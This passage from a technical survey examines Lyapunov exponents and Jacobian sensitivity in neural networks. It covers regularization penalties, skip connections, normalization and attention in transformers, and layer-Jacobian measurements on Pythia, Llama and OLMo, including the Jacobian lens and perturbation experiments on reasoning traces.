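Kuehn and Wöhrer leave image classification to future work, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a test of their early-window penalty on images. They expect higher-dimensional problems to require penalizing a few leading exponents instead of just the first. Panahi and colleagues take the opposite approach, concentrating hidden expansion at the boundary instead of flattening it, but they have shown this only on the two moons dataset, not on images.

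In related work, *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) trained image classifiers containing a neural ODE to satisfy a stability bound, and found them less vulnerable to attacks than the same classifiers with ordinary training. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalized the length of the longest row of the Jacobian, which is the largest gradient norm of any logit. They report better generalization on images than with earlier Jacobian penalties. For ten classes, Λ₁ is at most √10 times this length, so penalizing it also limits the maximal exponent.

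Some methods for neural ODEs control the eigenvalues of ∂f/∂x instead. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration* (2026) describes one by Kang and colleagues that makes the eigenvalues' real parts negative at equilibrium points, where the state stops moving. Small perturbations there eventually die out, but they can still grow over a finite time. For example, if ∂f/∂x has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), both eigenvalues are −1, yet a perturbation can grow 3.7-fold within one time unit.

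### Signs of too much suppression

The clearest sign that a penalty is too strong is lower accuracy on both the training data and new inputs. In the second network of Kuehn and Wöhrer, penalizing the full flow slowed training and limited what the dynamics could do. The size of the penalty can reveal the problem early. At the strength Hoffman and colleagues used, the unregularized photograph network would have had a penalty of about 66, whereas guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3. Such a large penalty dominates training until the Jacobian has shrunk considerably.

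If accuracy does not drop, the stretching may have moved to a part of the network that the penalty does not cover. For example, if the flow's expansion falls from 20 to 5 while the output layer's rises from 1 to 4, and their directions align, the logits are as sensitive as before. Computing ln Λ₁ separately for the penalized window, for the rest of the flow, and from the input to the logits can detect this. If only the first value falls, the network has moved its expansion instead of reducing it. The value for the logits can also fall just because all the logits have shrunk, and dividing their expansion by their margin corrects for this.

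The penalty acts only at training points, so stretching can also move to other inputs. A tanh network can lower the exponent at the training points by saturating its neurons, while its output still changes steeply in the gap between the classes. Computing exponents along lines from one class to the other will show whether this has happened. A steep change far from the data can be harmless, so the decisive check is whether the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class has become larger.

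## Measuring residual networks and transformers

Language models are transformers, which add skip connections, normalization and attention to the plain stacks of layers that the previous sections mostly covered. The definition of the exponent stays the same, but each addition changes the factors of the Jacobian, and attention also changes what counts as the state.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + f(x) and has the Jacobian I + A, where A is the Jacobian of f. If the largest singular value a of A is below 1, all singular values of I + A lie between 1 − a and 1 + a. With a = 0.1 in each of 12 layers, the stack multiplies the length of a small perturbation by at least 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 and at most 1.1¹² ≈ 3.14. Without the skip connections, the same layers would shrink every perturbation by a factor of at least a trillion.

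The structure of A determines where in this range the stack falls. In the following examples, the largest singular value of A is always 0.1.

| A in each of 12 layers | Singular values, one layer | Singular values, 12 layers | λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(0.1, −0.1) | 1.1, 0.9 | 3.14, 0.28 | 0.095 |
| diag(0.1, −0.1) and diag(−0.1, 0.1) in turn | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.94, 0.94 | −0.005 |
| Rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0) | 1.005, 1.005 | 1.06, 1.06 | 0.005 |
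| Rows (0, 0.1) and (0, 0) | 1.051, 0.951 | 1.77, 0.57 | 0.047 |

In the second row, each layer shrinks the direction that the previous layer stretched, so the stretching cancels. In the third, each layer is almost a pure rotation by 5.7 degrees. The fourth is a shear. Its eigenvalues are all 1, yet the stack stretches one direction by a factor of 1.77. A matrix like this, whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular, is called non-normal, and its eigenvalues poorly predict growth over a finite number of layers.

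In trained layers, A can be far from small. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the ratio of A's Frobenius norm to that of I + A falls from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. The identity therefore contributes little to the early layers. The small-A approximation works better before training. In an untrained copy of another model, OLMo 3 7B, the eigenvalues cluster near 1 in every layer after the first.

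### Normalization

Transformers keep the numbers inside them in a workable range by normalizing each token's vector. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides the vector x by S, the root-mean-square size of its entries. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write its Jacobian as

(1/S) ( I − xxᵀ/|x|² ).

The bracket removes any change along x, and the factor 1/S rescales the rest. Layer normalization first subtracts the mean of the entries, so it also removes any change that adds the same number to every entry. Both versions usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain afterwards. If the hidden state doubles in size, a perturbation of fixed length has half the effect on whatever follows the normalization. This is a good reason to compare the growth of a perturbation with the growth of the state.

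Most current language models normalize the input of each sublayer but not the skip connection, so the sublayer computes x + F(norm(x)). Lengthening x slightly does not change norm(x), so the output changes by the same amount as x. The sublayer's largest singular value is therefore at least 1 for any weights, and its exponent can't be negative. If the normalization comes after the addition, as in the original transformer, the layer maps perturbations in some directions to zero (two per token with layer normalization, one with RMSNorm), and the corresponding exponents are minus infinity.

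### Attention and discrete text

Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the earlier ones. The weights also depend on these tokens, so the state is the list of all token vectors. For 16 tokens of width 768, the state has 12,288 numbers.

Jaca and colleagues split the effect of a small change into two parts: the change in the vectors that attention averages and the change in the attention weights. They argue that the first part can mix perturbations but not amplify them beyond what the fixed weight matrices do. This is true of the largest change to any single token, but not of the Euclidean length over the whole sequence, which their calculation uses. If 16 tokens all attend only to the first one, attention copies a change in that token 16 times, and the Euclidean length of the change grows by a factor of 4. They found that the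 largest singular value of attention grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, and copying alone could produce this growth.

Exponents from contexts of different lengths are therefore hard to compare. A factor that grows with the square root of context length would increase eightfold between 16 and 1,024 tokens. An eightfold increase in just one layer of a 12-layer model would add 0.17 to the exponent.

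Text is discrete, so researchers cannot perturb it by an infinitesimal amount. They instead perturb the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) or the hidden states at a later layer. Almost none of these perturbed vectors correspond to any text, and a typo or synonym changes the embeddings by a finite amount, so the exponent does not measure sensitivity to such changes.

The linear description works well for small enough changes to the embeddings. Jaca and colleagues perturbed one token in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that the size of the change in the middle layers was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A linear response would give an exponent of exactly 1. The perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. For perturbations below a certain size, half-precision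 rounding error dominated.

### Exponents during the training of Pythia

Farid measured how training changes the exponents of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two language models whose developers published saved versions from throughout training. The models have 70 and 160 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Farid tested 11 saved versions of the smaller model, which has six layers, and six of the larger one, which has twelve. For each version, Farid perturbed all 16 tokens of a prompt and averaged the results over eight prompts.

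For each layer, Farid computed the logarithm of the largest singular value, ln σ, and subtracted the growth of the hidden state. Farid also computed the whole stack's exponent per layer from its largest singular value, but without subtracting that growth. The quantity κ is the ratio of the logarithm of the stack's expansion to the sum of the layers' ln σ. It equals 1 if every layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most.

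| | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average layer, minus state growth | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole stack, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| κ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

In the smaller model, a typical layer initially stretched its most sensitive direction about twice as much as the hidden state grew. After training, it stretched that direction about ten times as much. The values were still rising when training ended, although the deepest layers had briefly become less expansive early on. The exponent of the whole stack changed much less and, in the smaller model, had settled by step 4,000 of 143,000.

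The contrast is even stronger if state growth is also subtracted from the stack's exponent. Training made the separate layers far more sensitive, but the sensitivity of the whole stack relative to the state was almost unchanged. State growth can be estimated by dividing the second row by κ, which gives the average ln σ of a layer, and then subtracting the first row. By this estimate, the stack's exponent relative to the state is about 0.3 before and after training in the smaller model, and falls from about 0.2 to 0.1 in the larger one.

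κ can fall even if the angles between the most stretched directions of consecutive layers stay the same, so a fall in κ does not establish Farid's conclusion that these directions become less aligned. Suppose that each of six layers doubles one direction and multiplies every other direction by 1.5, and that the six doubled directions are mutually perpendicular. The expansion of the stack is then 2 × 1.5⁵, or 15.2, and κ is 0.65. If each layer stretches its special direction tenfold instead, κ drops to 0.31, although the six directions are still perpendicular. The measurements do establish that a smaller share of each layer's strongest stretching survives to the end of the stack. Determining whether the alignment changed requires measuring the angles.

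### Layer Jacobians of larger models

Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap of these directions in models with billions of parameters. In May 2026 they published exact layer Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B at three stages of its training, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they compared the 64 leading output directions of the first with the 64 leading input directions of the second. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space, and random directions give about 0.016 in Llama and OLMo.

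The overlap in OLMo rose from 0.016 before training to 0.032 after. With the identity removed from each Jacobian, it rose from chance to 0.060. In Llama, the overlap stayed near chance in every layer except the last. Alignment was therefore weak in all cases, and it increased slightly in OLMo, the only model measured both before and after training. This fits Farid's values of κ if training mainly enlarged the strongest stretching of each layer. Fernando and Guitchounts also cite a study of more than 30 models by Aubry and colleagues, in which alignment between layers correlated with benchmark performance.

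The two sets of measurements differ in model size and in what they describe. Farid's describe the response to a perturbed text, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts's describe a layer's response to a single token. Fernando and Guitchounts used only the last token of each text, which could attend only to itself, so its attention weight was always 1. Their derivatives are exact for that calculation, but they omit the coupling between tokens and any effect of changing attention weights.

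Fernando and Guitchounts also found that in Llama, the overlap between a layer's leading input and output directions rises from 0.04 near the start of the network to 0.70 near the end, because the skip connection makes up more of the Jacobian in later layers. In OLMo, training lowered the overlap in the middle layers from above 0.95 to 0.65.

They emphasize that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which indicates rotation. This figure alone is not evidence of learned structure, because a random matrix of the same size with independent Gaussian entries has only about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex.

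To see how many directions survive the whole stack, they computed the effective rank,

exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ), with pᵢ = Λᵢ² / Σ Λⱼ².

The effective rank is k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. It is 436 for Llama's last layer and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For the whole of OLMo, it fell about eightfold in training, from 326 to about 42. The true drop could be larger, because the calculation kept only 512 singular values and so capped the untrained figure. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the drop as two orders of magnitude, but they compare the trained stack with a single untrained layer.

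Eigenvalues do not explain this concentration because, as in the shear example, growth over many layers depends on the non-normal part of each layer. In Llama, removing the non-normal part of every layer while keeping the eigenvalues raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. Doubling the non-normal part instead lowered it to 2.5.

These last calculations use layer Jacobians averaged over 1,000 texts, so the effective rank need not match that of any actual input.

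### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, which uses averaged Jacobians to read a language model's hidden states. For each layer, the method takes the derivative of a token's final hidden state with respect to that layer's hidden state at the same or an earlier token, and averages it over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix. The lens multiplies a hidden state from that layer by the matrix, then applies the model's usual last step to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. For example, when a model was asked to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

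Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out in October which directions survive the averaging. For an input direction v of length 1, they write the length of the averaged response as a product of three numbers:

- the average growth of a perturbation along v, whose logarithm divided by the number of layers is an effective finite-time exponent;
- the lag coherence, between 0 and 1, which is high if the response points the same way at successive later tokens;
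- the context coherence, also between 0 and 1, which is high if the response is the same in different texts.

The leading singular value of the lens is the largest product that any direction achieves. Suppose one direction always grows tenfold, but its response points one way in half of all texts and the opposite way in the other half. The responses cancel in the average, so this direction contributes 0. Another direction that grows threefold and always responds in the same way contributes 3. The leading direction of the lens can therefore differ, at every input, from the direction that stretches most.

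In four open language models, Ostrow and colleagues showed that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian clearly differ from those of individual Jacobians. They tested the theory only on toy problems, where a sequence of tokens gives partial information about three hidden variables. The lens of a two-layer transformer ranked the variables in the predicted order when they differed in persistence, and did so in almost every run when they differed in lag coherence. The results for context coherence were noisier. No one has yet tested whether these three quantities explain the lens's results in a large language model.

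### Layers, loops and generated tokens

Ostrow and colleagues' simplest model has one exponent for depth, χ, and another for token position, μ. The effect of a perturbation T layers higher and τ tokens later has size exp(Tχ + τμ). With χ = 0.1, μ = −0.05, T = 16 and τ = 20, this is exp(1.6 − 1), or about 1.8. Both exponents describe a fixed text, so they don't measure what happens when a perturbation changes the next word and the model continues from there.

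A generation exponent would treat each new token as one step of time. Its scale differs greatly from that of a depth exponent. A rate of 0.1 per layer means about 25-fold growth over 32 layers, while 0.1 per token would mean growth by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ over a thousand tokens, if it could continue that long. Farid writes that nobody has measured this exponent for language models.

Jaca and colleagues tried to estimate a Lyapunov exponent from reasoning traces, the long intermediate texts that some models write before answering. They slightly perturbed the prompt's embeddings in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and always selected the most likely next token. In about 90% of cases, the original and perturbed runs first produced identical text, while the distance between their hidden states stayed small or even shrank. Once the runs produced different tokens, the distance jumped and then levelled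 off. Because of these jumps, an exponential curve fitted the data poorly and they could not obtain a robust exponent, so they used the number of tokens before the first difference instead.

They interpret the jumps as a sign of chaos. The experiment shows that tiny changes can lead to different texts, but a threshold can cause this without exponential growth. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, almost any change can reverse their order. Rounding may also have contributed, because the initial perturbations had lengths of 0.00025 to 0.0005, which is about the spacing of half-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1.

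A further experiment shows that attention carries the perturbation forward. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very small attention windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, the texts stayed identical because the perturbed prompt left the window before it could change a token. With large windows, the runs diverged after a delay.

Some networks repeat the same layer many times, and the number of repetitions is a third kind of time over which exponents can be measured. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, trained such networks to solve Sudoku puzzles with 16 repetitions of one attention layer. Because every repetition uses the same weights, the long-run exponent is meaningful here, unlike in an ordinary trained network.

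The experiments varied the step size and the size of the weights and compared each network's exponent with its accuracy. Only networks with normalization reached high accuracy, and those that did had exponents near zero, at most about 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, a perturbation grows about fivefold over 16 repetitions. Networks whose design forces them to settle down had negative exponents and lower accuracy.

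This supports the idea that such networks work best when the exponent is near zero, but normalization may be responsible for both the near-zero exponent and the better accuracy. Tomihari and Karakida prove that normalization limits the growth per step. It also keeps the size of the state stable, which may directly help accuracy. A fairer test would compare normalized networks with different exponents. Tomihari and Karakida's models also lacked feedforward sublayers, positional information and a mask to hide later tokens, all of which ordinary language models have.

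### Which findings from small classifiers carry over

The best-supported finding is that the product of the layers' largest singular values overestimates the whole network's expansion. In the trained Pythia-160M, κ is 0.22, so the logarithm of the true expansion is less than a quarter of the logarithm of that product. Results from Llama, OLMo and Gemma also support the idea that a few directions dominate in deep networks, though averaging and the single-token context limit this evidence. These models pass on between about 6 and 40 directions, whereas the deep two-dimensional classifiers of Storm and colleagues passed on essentially one.

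Training did not centre the exponents on zero in Pythia, where the exponent of the whole stack started positive and rose. This doesn't refute the result for narrow classifiers, because a transformer's hidden state can grow from layer to layer, whereas tanh keeps the hidden state of those classifiers bounded. Once state growth is subtracted, the exponents of the trained stacks are closer to zero, but two small models are too few to establish a pattern.

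None of these studies of transformers tested whether ridges of high exponents mark decision boundaries. The "boundary" units of Fernando and Guitchounts lie between groups of correlated coordinates and are unrelated to classes. Liu and colleagues reported averages for ResNet50 and BERT-mini, but these do not show where in input space the exponents are high. The closest evidence comes from Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, whose residual network magnified the region between images of a horse and a frog, but they measured volume, not the maximal exponent.

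One could test for ridges in a language model with two prompts of equal length that lead to different next tokens. One would move in small steps along the straight line between their embeddings and record where the most likely token changes and where the exponent peaks. The exponent is most informative when measured at the last hidden state, because with two competing tokens the exponent at the probabilities peaks almost automatically. When more than two continuations are plausible, as is common in ordinary text, the theory of Panahi and colleagues allows the exponent at the probabilities to have a minimum on the boundary. The test should therefore begin with prompts that leave only two likely tokens.
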